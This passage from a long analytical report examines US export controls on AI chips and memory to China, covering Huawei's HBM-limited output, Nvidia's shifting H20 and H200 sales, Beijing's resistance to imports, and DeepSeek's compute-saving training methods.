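The model also assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as Cambricon, Alibaba and others compete for it. Even if Huawei got all of it in 2028, the gap would shrink only from about 100 times to about 65 times.

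A larger uncertainty for 2028 is how much memory Nvidia's Rubin Ultra chip will have. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes. Early reports put it at about 1,000, and recent ones suggest it could be as little as 192. At 1,000 gigabytes per chip, Nvidia could make only about a quarter as many chips from the same supply of memory, and the gap would fall to about 25 times. At 192, it would rise to about 130 times.

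The choice of measure matters too. Bandwidth is often the better guide to decoding, and by that measure the 2028 gap is 32 times.

### Why the actual gap is smaller

Nvidia's actual lead over Huawei in 2026 is about 26-fold because China makes only enough high-bandwidth memory for a seventh of Huawei's output. Adding the other sources of memory that Epoch AI identifies one at a time shows how much each contributes.

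| Memory included | Huawei's output (H100-equivalents) | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM | 121,000 | 190× |
| + slower memory, probably Chinese | 500,000 | 46× |
| + the stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 840,000 | 27× |
| + HBM smuggled in 2026 | 880,000 | 26× |

The gap of nearly 200 times therefore applies only to Chinese HBM. With the slower memory in the 950PR, Huawei could probably reach 500,000 H100-equivalents without any foreign memory, though three-quarters of that computing power would be in chips best suited to prefill.

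Smuggling could make up for part of the lost stockpile, but it would have to grow enormously to bring Huawei's output much closer to Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers would cost over $40 billion and raise Huawei's output to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

### Who pays for CXMT's expansion

The control clearly restricts Chinese production now. Patel and colleagues calculated that with enough HBM Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascend chips in 2025, instead of the 805,000 possible even with the stockpile. They also report that Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM controls in trade talks, but did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. Beijing had some reason to hide which restriction hurt it most, but CXMT's decision to start production with such low yields also suggests that it was the HBM controls.

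The control also gives CXMT customers it would otherwise have struggled to win. CXMT's HBM3E is slower than SK Hynix's and will probably cost more, so few companies with a free choice would buy it. But CXMT began developing HBM3E as early as 2024, possibly before the rule. Chinese buyers were already expecting restrictions that year, so it is hard to separate the rule's effect from that of anticipating it.

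Most of the money for CXMT's expansion comes from profits, a share listing and state investment. The company expected revenue of 110–120 billion yuan ($16–18 billion) and a net profit of 66–75 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Two memory chipmakers push ahead with IPOs* (2026). Yicai's *China's Listed Memory Chipmakers Swing to Over CNY100 Billion Profit* (2026) attributes the industry's profits to a rise in memory prices driven by AI. CXMT also raised money by listing its shares in Shanghai in July, and a state fund had earlier invested $2 billion.

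HBM contributes little to these sums. At $15 a gigabyte, the price Epoch AI uses to estimate smuggling, the 23 million gigabytes in Huawei's 950DTs would be worth about $350 million. Even at four times that price, this memory would bring in less than a tenth of CXMT's revenue for half a year. HBM takes up under 9% of CXMT's wafers in 2026.

CXMT can afford to expand because of the worldwide memory boom, and the control helps explain why it puts some of the new capacity into HBM. Ordinary memory is very profitable, so CXMT gives up easy sales whenever it uses a wafer for HBM and most of the output fails. Pressure from Beijing to replace Nvidia's chips probably also influences its decision to make HBM.

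The benefit to China will take years to outweigh the harm. Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could make five million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited memory, which would equal about four million H100s. That is an upper limit, because foreign suppliers might not have had that much HBM to sell. Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to support about one million H100-equivalents in 2028. In its optimistic scenario for 2030, China makes 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, and Huawei reaches 12–18 million H100-equivalents.

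## Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market, from the H800 to the H200

Controls on finished chips limit what China can buy, and Washington has changed them far more often than the controls on tools and memory, which limit what China can make. Since 2022 Nvidia has designed three weaker chips for China, lost permission to sell each of them, regained it for one, and then received permission to sell a much better chip.

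Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and hold back Huawei. These reversals help test his argument because they show what Chinese companies and officials did when American chips were available and when they were not.

### Chips designed to fit the rules

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded two thresholds, one for how fast it calculates and one for how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections of its A100 from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold it as the A800. The H800 was an H100 with its connections slowed from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. Both modified chips were as fast as the originals in the calculations AI mostly uses. Slow connections matter most in training, when thousands of chips exchange results. Programmers can avoid part of the delay by having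 the chips calculate while data is in transit.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped using connection speed as a test. Any AI chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, which ruled out both the A800 and the H800. Lower thresholds, starting at 2,400 for most chips, restricted some weaker ones. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368. Nvidia had cut the chip's processing speed to about a seventh of the H100's but kept the fast connections and fitted faster memory.

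The figures below are the peak speeds Nvidia publishes.

| Chip | When Nvidia could sell it to China | 16-bit operations (trillions a second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Connection speed (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 312 | 2.0 | 400 |
| H800 | Early 2023 to October 2023 | 989 | 3.35 | 400 |
| H20 | Late 2023 to April 2025, and again from August 2025 | 148 | 4.0 | 900 |
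| H200 | 2026, under licence | 989 | 4.8 | 900 |

The H20 was better than its processing score alone would indicate. With the 80-billion-parameter model used above to compare Huawei's two Ascend 950s, an H20 can generate 50 tokens a second for a single user, the same as the Ascend 950DT, which Huawei is only now bringing to market. But the H20 takes about 1.1 seconds to process a 2,000-token prompt, compared with 0.32 seconds for the 950DT. Huawei's 910C calculates more than five times as fast as the H20 but has a fifth less memory bandwidth. Chinese companies therefore had good reason to buy H20s for running models, but much less for training them.

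The H200, which has no such weakness, would process the same prompt in 0.16 seconds and generate 60 tokens a second. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, calculate that the change in policy shrinks the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. Those ratios match the total processing performance of Nvidia's B300, about 56,000, divided by that of the H20 and the H200, respectively.

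### Reversals in Washington

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter. The company took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use, and expected to lose another $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. In July the administration changed its mind, and in August it agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue.

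The payment did not reduce the security risk that had justified the control, and it can't have raised much money. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter ending in October 2025, 15% of which is $7.5 million.

Donald Trump then met Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News. Washington collects the money as an import tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, probably because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

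Under the January 2026 rule, case-by-case review applies to chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. The exporter has to show that American customers have enough supply, and the processing power it ships to China cannot exceed half of what it sells in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips.

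By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten companies to buy H200s. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* lists Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com and distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn among them. Each could buy up to 75,000 chips, about 750,000 in total, but Nvidia had not delivered any.

Deliveries began in the autumn. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Assuming a price of $25,000 per chip, that would be 96,000 chips. Together they would have about 11% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei's total 2026 output.

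On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was "no longer shipping" these products to China and had no current plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that Kress gave no reason. Huang had resigned over allegations about his private life and returned 11 days later, and the announcement came between the two events. Nvidia may have stopped because of the scandal, because Beijing was blocking imports, or both. The US government had already approved the sales, so the halt is poor evidence about the effects of an American ban.

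### How Beijing discouraged purchases

China began to resist the H20 almost as soon as Washington allowed its sale again. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the chip, meaning hidden features that would let outsiders track it or switch it off. Nvidia denied the chip had any. In August, Bloomberg reported that officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.

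Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, may have made this worse by stating the dependence argument in public. He had said on television in July that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders found the remark insulting and that it contributed to the campaign against the H20.

The campaign worked. H20 sales fell by about 99% between the quarter ending in April 2025 and the quarter ending in October, even though Nvidia could get licences again by August. Kress said that large orders had not come because of geopolitics and stronger competition in China.

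Customs officers enforced the policy at the border. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that China had sent teams to its main ports to check shipments for Nvidia chips. In January 2026, according to Reuters, customs authorities told their agents that the H200 could not enter the country.

Later that month, while Huang was visiting China, Beijing relented and approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to a report carried by LexisNexis. Washington's terms were then stricter than Beijing's, since the American limit of 75,000 chips per buyer would have allowed the three companies only 225,000. But Beijing soon told technology companies to pause their orders, and the State Council, China's cabinet, pressed ahead with a security review meant to reduce reliance on American chips. Quartz (2026) also reports that transactions froze after buyers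 received direction from Beijing.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese officials had also considered a proposal to require companies to buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with every H200. Under such a rule, Nvidia sales would bring orders to Huawei or Cambricon rather than reducing their sales, contrary to the assumption behind the dependence argument. It is unclear from public reports how widely officials have applied the idea.

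AsiaOne reports that by November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. If all 600,000 had sold for a total of $2.4 billion, each chip would have cost only $4,000, so Nvidia cannot have counted most of them as sales that quarter.

Beijing is prepared to give up a lot of computing power and memory by leaving these chips in storage. They have about two-thirds of the computing power of all the AI chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. They also contain 85 million gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, nearly four times as much as Epoch AI expects Huawei to get from Chinese producers this year. Beijing has held the chips back while a memory shortage limits Huawei's output.

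David Feith, a former White House technology official now at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, suggests several reasons for this reluctance in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026). Some Chinese officials may want to force the country's laboratories to use Huawei's chips, while others may be holding out for Nvidia's better Blackwell chips. Chinese companies may also feel less need for the H200 because they already get better chips through smuggling, rental and purchases abroad. All of these explanations could be true, and if so, the refusal sets China back less than the Hong Kong stockpile alone suggests.

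### Market shares

By May 2025, Huang put Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market at 50%, down from nearly 95%, and that October he put it at zero. He was referring to new sales of advanced chips, since Chinese data centres still have many Nvidia chips.

In earlier years, however, Nvidia's sales to China, including Hong Kong, rose from $5.8 billion in the year to January 2023 to $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025, according to its annual reports. The totals include gaming chips, but much of the growth came from AI. Because the market was growing so quickly, Chinese competitors could win a larger share of it while Nvidia's sales nearly tripled.

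TrendForce provides the most recent comparable estimates for China's AI server market, which Deng (2026) reported in June in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*.

| Supplier | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign companies, including Nvidia and AMD | 34% | 21% |
| Chinese chip companies, led by Huawei and Cambricon | 46% | 56% |
| Chinese internet companies' own designs | 20% | 23% |

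Most of the share that foreign companies lose goes to Huawei, Cambricon and other chip companies. Huawei is the larger of the two leaders by a wide margin, with roughly 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Cambricon's revenue grew more than fortyfold in the first half of 2025 but came to only 2.9 billion yuan ($400 million), less than a tenth of what Nvidia earned from the H20 in a single quarter that year.

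The growing Chinese share may include chips manufactured outside China. Feith warned in June 2026 that a gap in the rules might let Chinese companies order advanced chips from TSMC or Samsung. Share of the server market is also a poor measure of computing power, because a server full of weak chips may cost as much as one with fewer, better chips.

### The case for selling

Huang's argument depends on software as much as on hardware. If Chinese developers can buy Nvidia chips, they write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software, and train their staff to use it. Switching becomes more expensive each year, and Huawei has fewer customers, less money for research and fewer experts reporting faults. A ban reverses these effects by giving Huawei a protected market, from which it can later expand abroad.

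The weakness of Huawei's software, CANN, partly supports this, because that weakness dates from the years when Chinese laboratories could buy any Nvidia chip they wanted.

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser in 2025, made a similar case when the administration allowed H20 sales to China again. He said the United States should not hand Huawei the whole Chinese market when Nvidia could compete for a large part of it with a less capable chip. His claim was more limited than Huang's, because he accepted that Washington should keep the best chips from China.

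Huang repeated the argument in a written statement to House members on 1 December 2026. He wrote that banning all chip sales would push China to expand its own industry, and that America could not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China". ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) points out that Nvidia has a financial interest in selling to China, since Huang had valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion.

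His written testimony to the Senate two days later was more cautious. Huang said the world's AI infrastructure should use American technology, but also that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. He left the policy to the government. At the hearing, he said he now believed smugglers were diverting computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026).

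### What imports would do to Huawei

The dependence argument assumes that Nvidia's sales reduce Huawei's. At present Huawei can sell every AI chip it makes, and a shortage of memory limits how many it can make. An H200 sold to Alibaba would therefore add to China's computing power without replacing a sale of Huawei's Ascend chips.

If Chinese companies bought all 750,000 H200s that the licences allow, China would end up with less computing power that year only if the sales stopped Huawei from making about 85% of its 2026 output. Huawei could not plausibly lose enough customers to cut production that much while it has a queue of buyers.

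Imports could still hurt Huawei by lowering its prices, which would leave it less money for research. Huawei could hardly have raised the price of the 950DT so sharply if its customers had been able to buy H200s freely. Laboratories that might have adapted their programs to Ascend chips would also stay with CUDA, and the effect on Huawei's software could last for years.

That makes the outcome in the 2030s harder to predict. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. If selling 750,000 H200s now reduced that by a tenth, China would make 1.2–1.8 million fewer H100-equivalents in that year alone, more than it had gained from the imports. But the scenario depends mainly on memory, tools and SMIC's yields. Selling H200s would not restore China's access to foreign tools or high-bandwidth memory, so Chinese factories would keep most of their reasons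 to buy domestic equipment. Even a reduction of a tenth therefore seems unlikely, though nobody has measured the effect.

Feith's main objection is that Beijing pursues self-reliance whatever Washington does. China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, drones and electric vehicles without comparable American controls, and he concludes that allowing chip sales would "subsidize" domestic substitution by giving Chinese companies computing power while they build replacements. These examples show that open trade does not prevent substitution, but they are weaker evidence of how fast it happens, and they are all successes. China also supported its chip toolmakers for two decades, with little result until the controls gave them customers.

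Feith also questions whether Nvidia's share of the Chinese market is a sensible goal. American companies sell cloud services and AI models as well as chips. If Alibaba uses Nvidia chips to build a better cloud service and sells it in other countries, Nvidia gains and its American cloud customers lose.

Others object to the sales because chips are scarce. A critic quoted in Abdullahi's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* says every chip Nvidia sells to China is one fewer for American companies. The January rule's supply conditions are meant to prevent this, but H200s still use memory and foundry capacity that could go into other chips. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong currently benefit neither country's AI companies.

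Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, opposes selling China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Amodei also has a commercial interest, opposite to Huang's, because Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories.

### What the reversals reveal

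Washington's reversals twice let Beijing choose whether to accept American chips, with the H20 in 2025 and the H200 in 2026, and both times it kept purchases far below what Washington allowed. If the ban had been permanent, nobody could have known how Beijing would choose. Sacks himself told Bloomberg in December 2025 that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted independence in semiconductors.

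This is strong evidence that lifting a control does not restore the earlier dependence. It is weaker evidence that the controls made no difference in the first place, because they may have convinced Beijing that relying on Nvidia was too dangerous. China had a policy of domestic substitution from 2014, but it let its companies buy almost all their AI chips from Nvidia until the controls began, and it started obstructing those purchases only after Washington had cut off one chip after another.

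Chinese chips also improved, which made it easier for Beijing to refuse Nvidia's. In 2021, refusing them would have crippled China's AI companies. By 2025 Huawei had the 910C, which calculated much faster than Nvidia's H20. The H200 is a harder decision for Beijing because Huawei has nothing as good, and Beijing has been less consistent about it. It blocked the chip, approved hundreds of thousands, paused the orders and then let in a small number.

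Beijing can also choose which companies get the chips. If it allows H200s only for work that Huawei's Ascend chips do badly, such as training the largest models, it gains computing power while reserving the rest of the market for Huawei. The Next Web reports that Beijing wants the delivered chips kept in Hong Kong, which would fit such a policy. Mainland companies could use them remotely while still buying Chinese hardware for their own data centres.

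Alternating between sales and bans combines disadvantages of both. A buyer planning a data centre needs to be sure of getting compatible chips and spare parts for years. After April 2025 no Chinese company could count on that from Nvidia, so the later offers created less dependence than steady sales would have. The periods of open sales also gave Chinese companies hundreds of thousands of chips that they would not have got under a steady ban.

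Congress is considering the AI Overwatch Act, which would make such reversals harder. The bill, which Feith supports, would write limits on the most capable AI chips into law and require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before it approves sensitive licences.

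## DeepSeek and the Chinese laboratories short of computing power

In December 2024 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released V3, a model it had trained on H800s, the chips Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 did about as well as leading American models of the time, and the company put its training cost at under $6 million. Some critics of the controls saw this as a second way for the policy to backfire. Besides helping Huawei, it might push Chinese developers who were short of chips to make better models with less computing power.

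### How DeepSeek saved computing power

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a training run on 2,048 H800s that took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about eight weeks. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run cost $5.576 million.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and each token goes to the eight that suit it best, plus one more that handles every token. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) calculate that training V3 took about 250 billion operations per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token, needs 2,448 billion.

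DeepSeek also compressed V3's attention memory, the data the model stores about a conversation, to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama. A conversation of 100,000 tokens then takes up 7 gigabytes instead of 52, on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of its training calculations, where other developers commonly used 16-bit ones. The 8-bit numbers take up half the memory, and the H800 can process them twice as fast, but they are so coarse that rounding errors can ruin a training run. DeepSeek gave each small group of values its own scale, so that one extreme value could distort only its own group. It also moved running totals into 32-bit numbers after every 128 terms. In trials with smaller models, the training loss (a measure of the model's errors) stayed within 0.25% of its level with 16-bit numbers.

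The H800's main weakness was its slow connections to other chips in the same server. DeepSeek spread V3's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, and exchanging data between servers took about as long as the calculations. Its engineers wrote a schedule, DualPipe, in which a chip processes one batch while the data for another is in transit. If the two steps take equally long and overlap perfectly, this halves the total time. The schedule required DeepSeek to keep two copies of the parameters in memory and reserve some of each chip's processing units for moving data. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts in at most four of the eight servers.

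The $5.576 million covers only the final training run and assumes the chips were rented. It excludes earlier research and the experiments DeepSeek needed to choose a design. Buying 2,048 H800s at an illustrative $25,000 each would have cost $51 million, before servers, networking and staff. DeepSeek also improved V3's reasoning using one of its R1 models, which solve problems by writing out long chains of steps. The 5,000 chip-hours it lists for that stage are probably too few to include making the R1 model. A competitor starting from nothing would therefore have to spend far more than $6 million to produce a model like V3.

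### Which savings the shortage prompted

Any laboratory would want most of these savings, however many chips it had.

| Technique | What it saves | Link to the export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Calculation | Weak: Google was using it before 2022 |
| Compressed attention memory | Memory | Weak: the H800's memory was as fast as the H100's |
| 8-bit training | Calculation and memory | Weak: Nvidia already offered software for it |
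| At most four servers per token | Traffic between servers | Weak: the controls did not slow these links |
| Calculating while data is in transit | Waiting time | Moderate: useful on any cluster, more so with slow links |
| Not splitting single calculations across chips | Traffic within a server | Strong: the controls slowed these links |

The last row shows the clearest response to the H800's limits. Developers often divide one large multiplication among the chips in a server, but Zhao and colleagues avoided this in training because the H800's links made it inefficient. The limit of four servers saves traffic on the network between servers, rather than on the links within them. Those links are about four times as fast as the network on an H800 cluster and would be about nine times as fast with H100s, so an American laboratory would have even more reason to keep traffic inside each server.

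The number of chips may have mattered more than their speed. DeepSeek designed a network for up to 16,384 chips but installed just over 2,000, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to "policy and regulatory constraints". A laboratory with 2,000 chips has more reason than one with 100,000 to have its engineers work for months on saving computing power. This is the best argument that scarcity helped, but nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have done with 16,000 chips. Its engineers also cared about costs before the controls. They had designed an earlier cluster, Fire-Flyer, to be cheap, and built it with A100s bought before the October 2022 rule.

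Efficiency by itself doesn't reduce America's lead. DeepSeek published its methods and much of its code, so American laboratories can use them too. If a technique doubles what every chip can do, a laboratory with ten times as many chips still has ten times as much effective computing power. China gains ground only from techniques that its rivals don't adopt or that help weaker hardware more.

### Did the controls push developers towards open software?

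V3 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) examines whether American restrictions encouraged this openness. Developers who fear losing access to foreign technology have good reason to prefer software they can copy, change and run themselves.

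The study counted forks, the copies that programmers make of a project on the code-sharing site GitHub, usually to modify it. It covered the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidises American chipmaking, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Jin and colleagues compared language-model projects with other projects. They also compared activity they linked to China with activity they linked to the United States. The baseline was the week before each event.

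Around these events, weekly forks (copies) per language-model project rose by 0.143 in the Chinese series and 0.012 in the American one. The difference of 0.131 amounts to one extra fork per project every seven or eight weeks.

Jin and colleagues describe this as an association, and their method cannot establish a cause. They did not know where the programmers were, so they classified forks by time of day, counting those made before 18:00 as Chinese and later ones as American. This gives China 18 of the 24 hours. If the times are in UTC, as in GitHub's records, the Chinese series also includes forks made during the European working day and the morning in New York.

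Other events could also explain some of the rise. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after that month's controls. The release gave programmers an obvious reason, unrelated to the controls, to copy language-model projects. Comparing these projects with other kinds doesn't solve the problem, because a popular new model increases interest in language models in particular. With only four events, one such coincidence can noticeably change the average.

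Jin and colleagues also report that Chinese research on compression, cheaper training and other ways to save computing power grew relative to American research after October 2022. But they count contributions to papers rather than measuring this work as a share of each country's AI research. Chinese AI research as a whole was growing faster than American AI research, so they could have found the same pattern even if Chinese researchers were no more interested in efficiency than before.

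A laboratory short of chips has a more direct reason to give its models away, because other companies would then supply the chips to run them. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* pointed out that releasing the parameters could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's own computers. This advantage probably makes openness more attractive to Chinese laboratories, but both governments had encouraged open-source AI before the chip controls tightened.

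### Signs that the shortage still hurts

Scientific American reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. A company that has to turn customers away loses revenue it could have spent on its next model.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The following year, DeepSeek tried and failed to train a model on Ascend chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the failure had delayed the model and that DeepSeek had returned to Nvidia chips for training. Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend, so Beijing's policy and Washington's are both to blame for the delay.

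The shortage may also affect which models Chinese companies release. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a commentary for the Chinese site ifeng, describes a lull of more than two months after Kimi K3. Chinese companies released only "Flash" models, built for speed and low cost, while American companies released several flagships. The lull ended in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro. 佘 describes Chinese laboratories as having less computing power and less money, and either could explain the lull.

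### Chips smuggled in or rented abroad

Chinese laboratories are less short of computing power than official sales figures suggest. Smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely "probably make up almost half of China's AI compute", according to Grunewald (2026) in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* If the true share is 45%, these chips add 82% to the computing power China gets from all other sources. Such estimates are uncertain because smuggled chips don't appear in published sales figures.

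Much of this computing power may be obtained legally. Before the November 2026 rule, a Chinese company could often legally rent Nvidia chips in a foreign data centre, although it could not have bought the same chips for use at home.

The best-known supplier is Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023. It bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to Grunewald. If each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, that would pay for 115,000 chips. Even if each chip were only as powerful as an H100, together they would have 13% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026.

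US officials have also investigated whether Megaspeed smuggled chips into China, though this remains unproven. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese firms installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington has not approved for China, in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. Chinese universities on American blacklists have also obtained Nvidia chips, according to procurement records described in Yang's *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (2026).

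These supplies weaken the arguments of both sides. The controls have reduced China's computing power by less than the rules imply. And if Chinese developers had many more chips than outsiders assumed, their models are poor evidence of what can be achieved with few chips.

### DeepSeek V4 and Huawei's chips

In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, the model it had tuned for Ascend chips. Its paper *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. On a text of one million tokens, it needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much attention memory. DeepSeek also stores the experts' parameters as 4-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 8-bit ones. These savings are especially valuable in China, where memory limits the supply of AI chips, but they help on Nvidia chips too.

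DeepSeek tested a new method on both Nvidia and Ascend chips that lets them calculate while data is in transit. In ordinary use, V4 ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast with this method as with strong existing programs. DeepSeek calculates that each gigabyte a second of connection speed is enough to support 6.1 trillion operations a second, and that faster connections bring little benefit. An Ascend 950, which does 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, would therefore need about 163 gigabytes a second, while Huawei advertises about 1,000 in each direction. Huawei's fast connections therefore probably cannot make up for the chip's slower calculation when running V4.

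Running a finished model is easier than training one. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training V4 models on a Huawei SuperPoD, a step towards full training. Post-training adjusts a model that has already learned from trillions of tokens. Post-training V3 took 5,000 of its 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 0.2%, though later models often need much more. Post-training on Huawei hardware is therefore weaker evidence that Ascend chips can train models than a complete training run, which DeepSeek failed to achieve on them in 2025.

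V4's size also suggests that DeepSeek remains short of chips. By a common rule of thumb, the main stage of training takes six operations per active parameter per token. V4-Pro has more active parameters than V3 and was trained on 33 trillion tokens rather than 14.8 trillion, so it needed about three times as much calculation. Leading training runs grow 4.2-fold a year by McGuire's figure, which would be nearly sevenfold over the 16 months between the two releases. DeepSeek might have chosen a smaller increase anyway to keep V4 cheap, but a laboratory with plenty of chips would have had less reason to.

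### How far behind Chinese models are

The best recent estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). It takes an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests, then finds when a publicly available closed model, one whose developer keeps the parameters private, first reached that score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so the gap was about three months. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

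The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's parameters on 4 November, but it will keep growing until a better open model appears. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and counting from that date would reduce the gap at release to 52 days.

Other tests mostly show a larger gap. They include those in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the British government's AI Security Institute, and in *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks.

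| Measure | Open-weight models tested | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | Raschka |
| General index, January to May 2026 | Leading models | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 | AISI |
| Public benchmarks, 2026 | Leading models | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models* |
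| Private benchmarks, 2026 | Leading models | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models* |

These figures compare open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, but the leading open models are Chinese. The smallest estimates may be too low, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and the gap is larger on private benchmarks. Epoch AI's cybersecurity result predates the release of K3.1 Pro's parameters, so that gap may have narrowed since.

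None of the figures includes American laboratories' unreleased models, and Raschka notes that these laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 two months before releasing it, K3.1 Pro would be about five months behind what Anthropic could do. Moonshot also had K3.1 Pro before releasing it, so the gap between the laboratories themselves would widen only by the difference between the two delays.

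Chips are only one cause of the lag, so it does not measure the effect of the controls. Amazon can buy as many Nvidia chips as it can afford, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind the closed models on the same date, almost twice as far as K3.1 Pro. Chinese laboratories may also have saved computing power by training on the output of American models, a method called distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse them of this. Moonshot replies that K3's gains came mainly from its own changes to the model's design. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved further after American companies had strengthened their defences. That is some evidence for Moonshot's account, though the company could have collected the output before then.

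Chinese laboratories can be only a few months behind despite a severe shortage of chips, because training one good model takes only a small part of a country's computing power. If DeepSeek trained V4-Pro as efficiently as V3, the main stage of training would have used about 6,000 H800s for eight weeks. That is less than 1% of the computing power of the AI chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The shortage matters more for the experiments before a training run and for serving customers afterwards. It also limits how many Chinese laboratories can attempt such a run.

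## What studies of firms and formal models find

Nobody can observe what Huawei or DeepSeek would have done without the controls, so economists estimate the effect by comparing companies that Washington restricted with similar ones it did not.

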